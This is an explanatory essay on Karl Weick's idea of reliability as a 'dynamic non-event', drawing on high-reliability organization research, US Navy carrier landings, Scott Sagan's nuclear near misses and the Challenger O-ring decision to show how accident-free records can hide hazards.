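# Reliability as a dynamic non-event in safety science

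## What "dynamic non-event" means and where the phrase comes from

In safety science, a *dynamic non-event* is a stretch of hazardous work that ends without an accident because the people doing it kept making adjustments. The American organizational psychologist Karl Weick introduced the phrase in a 1987 article for *California Management Review*. He used it to describe reliability, though later writers have mostly applied it to safety. The idea matters in practice because organizations commonly judge their safety by their accident record, and a record with no accidents looks the same whether people worked hard to prevent them or were merely lucky.

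Weick was writing about organizations whose technology had become more complex and more prone to accidents. He proposed that the human side of such an organization had to become more complex too, to match the system it was running. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a US government abstract of the article of the same title, reports that he took examples from air traffic control and NASA. He recommended better communication, more delegation of responsibility and praise for reliability. He also recommended storytelling, since people who exchange stories about a system learn its potential errors and how to handle them. Stories are more useful where trial and error is too dangerous. Karlene Roberts, a psychologist who helped to found the research that Weick joined, writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that these organizations fear that "the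 first error will be the last trial".

### The work and its outcome

In the article, Weick explains "dynamic" as an ongoing condition in which "problems are momentarily under control due to compensating changes in components" (quoted in Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019, *HRO and RE*). When something in the system changes, a person or device elsewhere adjusts to make up for it. Because the control is momentary, a good hour doesn't guarantee that the next will be good too. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe explained "non-event" in 2013, writing that people rarely notice successful outcomes and that when safe outcomes are constant, there is nothing to pay attention to.

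Haavik and colleagues point out that "dynamic" refers to the work, meaning the timely adjustments people make, while "non-event" refers to its outcome, the absence of an accident.

A heart operation on a newborn baby illustrates both the "dynamic" and the "non-event". James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, describes it in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, drawing on the observations of the researcher Jane Carthey. The surgeon forgot a swab in the cavity around the heart. The scrub nurse counted one swab missing and repeatedly told the team, but the surgeon carried on. The swab was pressing on the right coronary artery, which nobody noticed because a heart-lung machine was doing the heart's work. After ten minutes the nurse said she would pass no more sutures or instruments. Unable to continue, the surgeon looked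 for the swab and found it, and the team avoided a crisis when the baby came off the machine. A table of surgical deaths would show only a successful operation, as if nobody had forgotten the swab.

Longer records help less than one might hope. Suppose one plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident on any given day, another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and the days are independent. The first plant has about a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of getting through a year without an accident, and the second has about a 96% chance (0.9999³⁶⁵). Each plant will probably have no accident that year, even though the first is ten times as dangerous, so an outsider who knew only that neither had one would have very weak grounds for telling them apart.

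### Invisible to whom?

A non-event can be invisible in two senses, and Haavik and colleagues think that Weick had both in mind. An accident that did not happen is invisible because nothing occurred. The nurse's refusal did occur, and forcefully, so it is invisible only to people who haven't had it pointed out to them. Non-events are awkward to count because of the first kind of invisibility, which is why Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist whose work later challenged Weick's wording, preferred the term "dynamic event". The second kind is easier to deal with because it depends on who is looking and where.

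Whether something looks like a non-event therefore depends on who is looking. Managers and equipment designers may have little idea how people actually do a job or why they do it that way, while the people who do it know very well. Haavik and colleagues take this point from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and they observe that workplace researchers have long used the ordinary word "work" for what safety scientists call events and non-events. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss identified one kind of work as "articulation work", the effort of getting things back on track after something unexpected happens. Formal procedures rarely cover this effort, so a manager who reads only the procedures will not learn of it.

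Sometimes even colleagues cannot see the work that keeps a system reliable. According to Surfing Complexity's *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, most work in technology companies happens alone at a computer, where an observer can follow conversations on Slack or Zoom but not much else. Incidents get an organization's limited attention because they are troubling, while people take green indicators as permission to focus on other things. This is one practitioner's account, not a survey, and the post laments that hardly anyone in the industry seems to study normal work, or at least write about it.

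The workers' own view is also limited. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argued that the many layers of protection in a modern plant or airliner make the system opaque to the people who run it. Almost no one can understand the whole system. An operator may know every adjustment she made today but not which safeguards elsewhere had already lapsed, or how much depended on her.

### Reliability, safety and the signs that precede an accident

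*A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* defines reliability as the capacity to produce results of a certain minimum quality on an ongoing basis, a definition it takes from the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman. Safety is freedom from harm to people, property or surroundings. An airliner that never leaves the hangar is safe but provides no service. A pump that keeps filling a tank after the tank is full is working reliably but may cause a disaster. The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to equating reliability with safety for reasons like these.

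Reliability and safety are most closely linked in the organizations that interested Weick. Roberts reproduces criteria by the physicist Gene Rochlin, under which such an organization must maintain both service and safety and cannot easily trade one for the other. That may be why writers moved so freely between the two words. Reason quoted Weick on reliability in one work and on safety in another, and the US Department of Energy's glossary *Safety Culture* defines safety itself as "a dynamic non-event", adding that constant adjustments produce the stable outcome. Weick's phrase described how steady performance comes about, but a reader who meets it as a definition of safety and remembers only "non-event" may conclude that an organization without accidents is a safe one.

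Three further terms describe what can be present even when no accidents have been recorded. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to a loss. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the forgotten swab. A *weak signal* is an early, ambiguous sign that something may be wrong.

All three are relevant to a death at a Nottingham hospital in 2001 that Reason analyses in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*. An 18-year-old, largely recovered from leukaemia, came in for chemotherapy. One of his drugs, vincristine, has to be injected into a vein because it usually does irreversible damage to the nervous system if it enters the spinal fluid. The hospital's protocol called for the spinal drug and the vincristine to arrive in separate packages on separate days, but somebody had put both in one package because the patient often missed appointments and was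 unlikely to come twice. The doctor supervising the injections had been in the job for three days. He read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose from the syringe, but not the route. When handed the second syringe, his junior asked whether the vincristine was meant to go into the spine, and the supervisor did not understand why the question mattered. The patient died just over three weeks later.

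By Reason's account, most of the conditions for the accident were already in place twenty minutes before the injection, though nobody had been harmed. The junior doctor's question was a weak signal of the hazard. If the supervisor had stopped to read the label, the result would have been a near miss, and a report of it might have alerted the hospital to the problem with its packaging.

The shared package also complicates the word "dynamic". Reason held that people's timely adjustments preserve imperfect systems in an uncertain world, and that managers who try to eliminate variability through procedures and automation undermine their most important safeguard. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote that high-reliability organizations treat human variability as a force to harness. But whoever combined the two drugs was also adjusting, for a kind reason, and created a hazard. The nurse who stopped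 the heart operation also departed from the expected routine, but in doing so removed a hazard. With a little luck, both departures would have ended in an uneventful day. An observer therefore needs to know how each adaptation affects the hazards, not just that people are adapting.

### Why protection loses to production

Reason inferred from Weick's phrase that people tend to take non-events for granted, particularly when they are under constant, strong pressure to produce. They see nothing, so they presume that nothing is happening and that this will continue if they carry on as before. In fact, holding an outcome steady takes a good deal of activity.

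The results of production, by contrast, are visible every day, in goods shipped or flights departed. A manager who drops an inspection sees the saving that week and, very probably, sees no accident for a long time afterwards. Experience then appears to confirm that the inspection was unnecessary, even to a manager who is not reckless.

Reason borrowed the anthropologist Constance Perin's image of the "unrocked boat" to describe the resulting condition. Perin had used it for the largely event-free years before the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London, when safeguards gradually wore away. Reason added the example of Barings Bank. Shortly before the bank collapsed, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later conceded that there had been no excuse for not making balancing the books the highest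 priority, but "there was always ...".

Reason chose each of these examples after the collapse, so they cannot show how often organizations neglect a safeguard without collapsing. But if neglect usually does not lead to collapse, that supports his mechanism, which depends on neglect having no visible effect for years at a time.

Outsiders add to the pressure. The safety blog post *Can safety be defined as reliability* quotes Weick, without a reference, as saying that people see nothing when others achieve reliability, so they assume it is easier than it is. The public ignores those who are best at it and gives them little reason to continue, so his advice to praise reliability makes sense.

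Organizations differ in how far they let short-term efficiency override reliability. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts that the first researchers to study high-reliability organizations reported that these organizations value operational reliability about as much as short-term efficiency. Reason's corollary is best read as a tendency that people can resist if they accept some sacrifice.

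Reason wrote that where accidents are rare, an organization should collect and analyse incidents and near misses, and regularly check the system's "vital signs". This gives managers data even when there are no accidents to study. However, a fall in near-miss reports can mean either fewer near misses or fewer people willing to report them. Reason recognized this dependence on willingness, and his approach requires a reporting culture in which staff trust that they will not suffer for honest errors.

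### Normal accidents and high reliability

Weick's article is part of a debate that the sociologist Charles Perrow opened in 1984 with his book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow's *normal accident theory* concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or easily follow. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance spreads fast. As Haavik and colleagues summarize it, the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and a prompt, uniform response, while interactive complexity requires decentralized control so that people close to the trouble can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that no organization can meet both demands in the long run, and that a system with both properties will eventually have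 accidents.

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that were prone to fail but had not, rather than starting with failures. Weick soon joined them. Roberts describes their basic question as what accounts for these organizations' exceptional ability to operate reliably under demanding conditions. The first three they studied were the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Organizations that run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect eventually became known as *high-reliability organizations*, or HROs.

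The group replied to Perrow that such organizations can switch between the two kinds of control. Decisions follow the hierarchy on a routine day, but when the tempo rises or an emergency begins, the people who know most about the problem make them, whatever their rank.

The debate between the two positions faded out in deadlock, and accident records alone probably could not have settled it. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen sooner or later, which no finite run of years without accidents can refute, and the Berkeley researchers started from such runs. La Porte and some others thought the theories were compatible. In their view, normal accidents are real but happen less often than Perrow's conditions suggest, and that gap is what needs explaining. Leveson and her co-authors, whom Haavik and colleagues cite, noted that the two sides might not be discussing the same organizations.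 Perrow's warning that backup systems can add to the risk concerned tightly coupled systems, while the HRO examples of backups that help came from loosely coupled ones.

What the HRO side did produce was an account of the "dynamic" half of Weick's phrase. Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld set it out in 1999 as five principles, to which they gave the collective name *mindfulness*:

- *Preoccupation with failure*: people look for small errors and report them, and, as Chassin and Loeb put it in *High-Reliability Health Care*, are never satisfied by many months or years without an accident.
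- *Reluctance to simplify*: people distrust tidy explanations, as at Diablo Canyon, where, according to a summary of the principles from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, staff remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way in which the plant could fail.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: people at every level keep a close watch on what is happening in the work at that moment.
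- *Commitment to resilience*: people build up the skills and resources to catch errors that have already occurred and correct them before they grow.
- *Deference to expertise*: decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of seniority.

Weick and his co-authors argued that unvarying performance cannot cope with the unexpected, so the principles conflict with the common picture of reliability as doing the same thing in the same way every time. In their account, which Reason relays in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, an HRO varies its activity but keeps its habits of noticing and interpreting constant. Conventional efficient organizations, by contrast, keep their activities stable while their members' understanding of what is going on varies. On this view, the scrub nurse who counted her swabs and refused to ignore the discrepancy is a better example of reliability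 than a theatre team that finishes on schedule.

Whether the five principles cause the good records is less certain. Roberts concedes that most research in the field "selects on the dependent variable". Researchers pick organizations that they believe are, or should be, highly reliable, then describe what they find there. Without a comparison group, they cannot tell whether organizations with worse records had the same habits. The approach is also somewhat circular, since a good accident record was part of what made an organization seem worth studying. Haavik and colleagues accept that the link between organizational arrangements and success is not yet well understood. The Berkeley researchers did, however, look at more than accident records. They had no earlier literature to guide their questions and found formal interviews and questionnaires of little value, so they made intensive case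 studies and observed the work in person, including aboard two aircraft carriers.

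## Aircraft carriers: the adjustments behind an uneventful day

On an aircraft carrier, much of the adjusting that Weick described happens out loud, so outsiders can observe it. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported what they saw aboard two US Navy carriers, the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They followed the ships, under four captains in all, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier, the USS Theodore Roosevelt. According to Flight Safety Australia, La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, persuaded the Navy to let them aboard. They said they spent "considerable time" on the ships, without giving a number of days, and cautioned that they had seen only a few aspects of the ships' operations.

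One senior officer compared the work to running San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Aircraft would land and take off at the same time, at half the usual interval, and the workers would be 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aircraft up close. His description of the workers was barely exaggerated, since nearly the whole crew changed every forty months or so and about half the officers left each year. Probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved and how they fitted together. The manuals were largely a list of past errors, so people could learn from them what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship run smoothly.

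So the crew had to keep teaching one another. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, moved between similar ships and took their knowledge with them, often as stories. All but the most junior people were training someone else while learning their own jobs. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that the turnover caused confusion, but they credited it with much of the ship's effectiveness. New officers questioned the usual way of doing things and old chiefs defended it, which kept even standard procedures under scrutiny. The researchers thought a stable, unchallenging routine was more dangerous because it breeds complacency, citing Weick's 1987 article.

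The way people used authority surprised them too. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but events on the flight deck move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw a danger. Superiors might criticize his judgment afterwards, but they did not punish him for being wrong and often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Officers planned the next day's flying mostly by arguing, in person and by phone, and rarely needed a superior to settle the matter.

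### One landing, step by step

A jet has to catch a cable with a hook under its tail to stop on a carrier's short deck. Machines below deck, which the Navy calls arresting-gear engines, control how strongly the cables resist, and crews must set them for the weight of each incoming aircraft. The Enterprise had four of these engines.

The jet first needs room to land, so the crew has to park the other aircraft properly, a job known as spotting the deck. The aircraft handling officer keeps track of them on a model of the deck and through a window. If he doesn't catch a badly parked aircraft in time, it can get in the way of the others or "lock" the deck so that nothing can move. One of the researchers tried parking aircraft on the model and locked it so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft into the sea.

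Next, someone has to identify the incoming jet's speed and weight. A mistake here is particularly dangerous because all four engines would receive the same wrong figure. As a safeguard, as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening on the same communications net. The chatter at first made little sense to the researchers. They came to realize that experienced sailors were mainly waiting for anything unexpected, and reacted almost at once when they heard it.

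Four teams, each in its own compartment, then set the engines by hand. If one team gets its setting wrong, the others do not share the error. Sailors also repeat the settings in the control tower and at the landing signal officer's station on the flight deck, which gives someone a chance to notice a mismatch. During the final approach, the landing signal officer judges by eye whether the jet is coming in correctly and can send the pilot around for another try. Any sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can also stop the landing.

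A small setting error that nobody catches may only damage the cable or the aircraft. But the cable can tear out the hook if it is set for a heavier aircraft than the one landing, and the jet may roll slowly off the end of the deck if it is set for a lighter one.

If one team made a setting error, a listener spoke up, and the team corrected it a few seconds before the jet touched down, this would have counted as an ordinary landing. The Navy treated corrected setting errors as "nonreportable" and kept no record of them.

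The Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. Those 250,000 landings took about a million engine settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced petty officers and deck officers estimated that there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the entire US fleet in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million settings.

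At that rate, a ship that made a million settings would have about a 37% chance of making no serious errors (0.999999 raised to the millionth power). The Enterprise's perfect record is therefore no evidence that it was better than the average carrier.

We also can't infer from the one-in-a-million rate how much correcting went on. In a made-up example, one crew might set one engine in a thousand wrongly and miss one in a thousand of those errors. Another might set one in ten thousand wrongly and miss one in a hundred. Both would have one uncorrected error per million settings. But a deployment involved 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so the first crew would correct about 35 errors and the second only three or four. If people stopped listening to the net, the first crew would miss far more errors than the second.

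### How crew members fit their actions to one another's

A dozen people on a radio net are useful only if they know what should happen next and care enough to interrupt when it doesn't. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain how crews manage this. They proposed that a crew has a "collective mind", meaning a pattern in how people relate their actions to one another's rather than a separate mind. The pattern has three parts. *Contribution* is what each person does. *Representation* is each person's understanding that their own actions and other people's form a connected system. *Subordination* is fitting their actions to the needs of that system.

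A sailor who sets an arresting engine contributes the setting. He represents the system if he keeps in mind that a pilot is about to depend on that setting and that three other teams are entering the same one. He subordinates his work to the system if he asks for a figure again because it sounded odd, even though he'd rather move on to the next job. Weick and Roberts called this *heedful* interrelating, meaning that people do it with care and attention. Another sailor could make the same movements out of habit, and on most days nobody could tell the difference.

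Their most memorable example is the bos'n in charge of deck operations, who got up an hour early each day to think about the deck he was going to create. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review for the Australian mining industry, stresses that he was imagining how particular crew members would respond, given their strengths and weaknesses, and how they would affect one another, rather than simply running through a list of tasks. In an essay on the deaths of firefighters at Mann Gulch in Montana, Weick observed that the carrier crew members who avoided accidents made sure they had a way out before they got into anything.

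Weick and Roberts argued that the more heedfully people relate their work to one another's, the better they can understand unexpected events and catch small errors. They also thought that a crew could be productive for a time without being reliable, in which case a high number of launches would be misleading evidence of safety. This seems plausible, but *Collective Mind in Organizations* uses flight decks only to illustrate the theory, which is much weaker than testing it. To test it, someone would have to rate how heedfully several crews worked before knowing how many errors each had let through.

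### Did these habits cause the good record?

The Berkeley researchers found overlapping checks, constant talk, flexible authority and continual training in an organization with few accidents. The carrier studies cannot show that these habits prevented accidents, because the researchers selected on the outcome, a weakness Roberts concedes in most research of this kind. They did not visit ships with terrible records to check whether the crews there talked just as much.

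Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, confirms that the group decided beforehand which organizations were highly reliable and never meant to sample a large number to find out. She calls the choice deliberate, whereas *How do we define "reliability"?* (2024), a post on a personal blog about leadership, calls it a convenience sample. Either way, the original project had no matched comparison group of organizations with similar equipment, missions and supervision but worse records.

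Without one, other explanations remain open. The Sustainable Minerals Institute review points out that all the organizations in the original research were closely regulated and had little direct exposure to market pressure. Air traffic controllers also have room that carrier crews lack. Rochlin and colleagues noted that controllers stay far from the limits of safety by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Some of their good record may come from that separation rather than from constant adjustment.

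Comparing the Navy with its own past does not settle the matter either. Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But postwar carriers also acquired angled decks, a lens system to guide pilots in, and air traffic control radar. The two totals don't show how much of the drop came from better equipment and how much from better crew habits, and they aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew each year.

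Carriers would be hard to compare properly. At one serious setting error per million, a ship would have one in roughly thirty deployments, each lasting six to eight months. Collecting enough of these errors to compare two ships would probably take longer than a researcher's career. It would be better to compare how often crews made and corrected errors, but the Navy did not record this.

Roberts thinks that high-reliability organizations probably keep some obsolete routines, and that her group probably failed to spot them because it knew little of the organizations' history. She tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an officer who reviewed an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why. A veteran of the previous war eventually explained that the man was holding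 the horses, which the crew no longer had. A visitor impressed by the crew's shooting might have thought the gesture contributed to it.

One could also introduce the habits somewhere new and see whether accidents fall. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed twenty articles about hospitals that had tried this, and the Sustainable Minerals Institute review reports the results. Serious safety events fell significantly, but the reviewers rated the evidence for a connection as low because the hospitals had changed other things during the same period.

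### What counts as "high" reliability?

Researchers can't choose a comparison group without knowing which organizations are highly reliable, and no one has set a measurable threshold. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, has pressed this objection for years and has called high-reliability organizations "very elusive creatures". In *Issues in safety science*, he argues that the theory is supposed to explain why these organizations perform so well, yet it is impossible to identify any real ones to test or refine it.

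Roberts's early test for a high-reliability organization was how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organization qualified if the answer was in the tens of thousands. The Enterprise, with 250,000 landings, easily qualifies. But the test counts only successes, so a ship would also qualify if it had been careless but lucky, or if it had made 250,000 landings and lost ten aircraft.

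An error rate would at least include the failures, but *How do we define "reliability"?* shows why a rate is not enough by itself. Airlines lose about one bag in a thousand, which the paper counts as the same level of reliability as one infection per thousand days that intensive care patients spend with a central line. An infection matters more than a lost bag, so a threshold would have to take harm into account. It would also have to specify what counts as an opportunity to fail, because one serious error per million settings sounds four times better than one per 250,000 landings, even though both describe the same performance.

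Rochlin did not think a threshold was the right thing to look for. He wrote in 1993 that "no truly objective measure is possible", and that what set these organizations apart was how effectively they managed risky technology, not their absolute accident rate. He worried that the label "high reliability" suggested a fixed standard and came to prefer "reliability-seeking". This approach avoids the need for a threshold but risks circularity. If organizations count as highly reliable because they are well managed, then finding good management in them is not a discovery.

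Bourrier recalls that an HRO was originally defined above all as an organization from which society demands failure-free operations. Returning to that definition may solve the problem, because researchers can find out whether society makes this demand without looking at the accident record. They could then study every organization that faces it and see what distinguishes the good performers from the bad. That project would differ from the Berkeley group's and be much larger.

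### Sagan's near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined an organization with a nearly spotless record. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. In *The Limits of Safety*, published in 1993, Sagan asked whether high reliability theory or Perrow's normal accidents theory better explained this history. The book opens by setting the two against each other, according to a review, *The Limits of Safety* (2004). Sagan tried to present high reliability theory, the more optimistic of the two, fairly. In a passage quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019), he denied that its supporters naively believed people to be perfectly rational. As he saw it, they believed that a well-designed organization could make up for people's failings.

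Sagan at first thought that a serious nuclear accident was a remote possibility and that the backup systems gave adequate protection. The military's history changed his mind. One of his cases is from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots believed that war had begun and were already starting down the runway when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop.

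That night would not appear in a history that listed only detonations and wars. Sagan found enough similar cases to conclude that luck had played a considerable part in the clean record. He also thought that military discipline, which the carrier researchers had counted as a strength, could encourage people to keep quiet about mistakes, so the organization learned less from its near misses than it should have.

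The false order at Volk Field came from a device meant to improve security. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) cite Sagan on the general point that redundancy can make a system more complex. Similarly, spare aircraft keep a carrier effective after losses or breakdowns, but they also crowd the deck and make it more dangerous to move anything. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that HRO researchers' conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

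La Porte and Rochlin replied to Sagan in 1994. Their title included the phrase "A Strawman Speaks Up", which suggests they thought he had misrepresented their position. According to Bourrier, Sagan was the first to cast the two theories as rivals and to call one optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte denied that they competed and said that his group's work followed up on Perrow's. Perrow did not accept that the work grew out of his theory, and he accused the group of getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

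La Porte and Rochlin's defence was reasonable. They had described how certain organizations worked without claiming that these could not fail, and they had not studied the nuclear commands. But if their research makes no prediction about how often accidents will happen, the Navy's good record cannot support it any more than Sagan's near misses can refute it.

Sagan's evidence also has a selection problem. He searched the documents for things that had gone wrong, so his cases don't show how often things went wrong or how many other errors the planned safeguards caught without incident. This hardly matters for his main claim, because even one night like the one at Volk Field shows that a clean record can hide a serious hazard.

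The two sides could still disagree about whether the officer in the car is evidence of luck or of an organization that recovers from its errors. I think it matters most whether the recovery would work again. On a carrier, people repeat and monitor the arresting-gear settings at every landing, so there is some reason to expect that they will catch the next error. At Volk Field, the recovery depended on one man reaching the runway in time.

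### Watching when nothing goes wrong

During the carrier fieldwork, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training before deployment to save money, so the ship had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. Rochlin and colleagues report that the crew succeeded, though the referees adapted their evaluation procedures to compensate. The researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher than usual, and that the officers and crew were openly unhappy with their own performance. Anyone who saw only the result would have missed this and concluded that cutting two weeks of training was an easy saving.

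This is better evidence that training matters than any number of safe landings, because the training had changed while the ship and the Navy stayed the same. It is still a single case, and the researchers knew about the cut when they judged the risk. They also suspected that a difficult exercise combining two usually separate ones had contributed to the Enterprise's recent grounding on a rock off San Diego. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organization that hates to admit it isn't ready until the situation is "far into the red zone". A crew in such an organization will adjust to almost anything, including a training shortage it should refuse.

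Observers therefore have to judge the adjustments themselves, and Bourrier asks how anyone can tell which are good for safety and which are bad. She studied four nuclear power plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers at some often made informal adjustments while workers at others made few. She traced the difference to how each plant was organized. Frequent adjustments might mean that a plant has resourceful workers or that its rules are impossible to follow.

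The arresting gear has a correct setting for each aircraft, so an observer can easily see whether a correction brought the gear's engine closer to it, and could count such corrections over a single deployment without waiting for an accident. There is no such standard for judging the evening's argument over the next day's flying. When an officer agrees to give up some maintenance time so that another squadron can train, even a researcher in the room may not know whether the ship has become safer.

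## The Space Shuttle: successful flights taken as proof of safety

The Navy kept no record of the arresting-gear errors that its crews corrected. NASA had better information about the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. It recovered them from the sea after almost every launch and took them apart, so engineers could see how close a flight had come to one kind of failure. They also had a clear standard, since hot gas was never supposed to touch the boosters' rubber seals. Gas damaged a seal on the second flight, in November 1981, and on many later ones. The Shuttle nevertheless completed 24 flights before a seal failed on 28 January 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and its crew of seven died.

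The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, published its report in June 1986. It concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

### How erosion became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. The segments met at field joints, where two rubber O-rings ran around the casing to keep hot gas in. The second ring backed up the first, or primary, ring, and a layer of putty was meant to shield both from the heat.

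In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a casing by filling it with water under high pressure. The joint opened slightly, though the designers had expected the pressure to close it. An open joint could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. A few months later he drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant problems. NASA kept the basic design and later adopted larger rings and thicker shims.

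On the second flight, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the review before the third flight. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so they reclassified the seal as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, and several managers kept assuming that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

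The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol offered a formal argument for continuing. It calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held pressure in a laboratory. Marshall's staff recorded that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches. The two figures differed by less than 6%, and the calculation applied only if the primary ring had sealed.

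On the seventeenth flight, in April 1985, a primary ring failed to seal in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the casing. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which meant that the Shuttle should not fly until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He argued that a weak leak test had failed to reveal a bad ring, and that a stronger test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect as well.

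The stronger leak test also caused damage. Technicians checked a joint by forcing air between its two rubber rings. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure. The air then blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rubber. The Rogers Commission found damage or soot in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights in the early years, when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, and on 88% after it reached 200. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol testified that they had known about the connection. They had adjusted the test to improve safety, as people in reliable organizations are supposed to do, but the change made erosion more frequent.

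The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision for years, used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which people come to accept a departure from safety norms because no disaster has followed it. Others have since applied the term widely, including to AI developers. At NASA the process took more than four years and went through official channels. Engineers measured the damage, wrote it up and explained why it was tolerable, and each explanation made the next damaged ring look familiar. By 1985 reviewers were spending little time on erosion because it was "within the data base" of earlier flights. Under such a standard, even a serious hazard can be accepted just because it has happened before.

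Information was also lost as it passed up to senior reviewers. After the fifteenth flight, the coldest so far, Thiokol noted in an 18-page briefing that cold made gas more likely to get past a ring, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the top-level review, the 18 pages had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but because of it, he and his colleagues did not discuss the launch constraint when they reviewed Challenger's boosters.

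### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and that evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned in July that the company might lose a flight, explained that cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The 53°F flight had left coal-black soot between the two rings. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

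According to testimony to the Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful Shuttle flights under the existing rules. Those rules set no temperature limit for the joints, and none of the 24 flights had tested whether one was needed.

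Thiokol's people left the call for a private discussion. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour, Thiokol's managers came back on the line and recommended launching.

Lund later told the commissioners that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly remembered it the same way.

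This reversal mattered because neither side's evidence was conclusive. Boisjoly admitted that he could not put numbers on his concern, and someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. NASA could cite a test in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. In the engineers' own bench test, a squeezed ring at 50°F had still not regained contact with the metal when they stopped the test after ten minutes. Challenger would have stayed on the ground if Thiokol had needed to prove from this evidence that the launch was safe. It flew because the engineers instead had to prove that the seal would fail, which was nearly impossible when no seal had yet failed completely.

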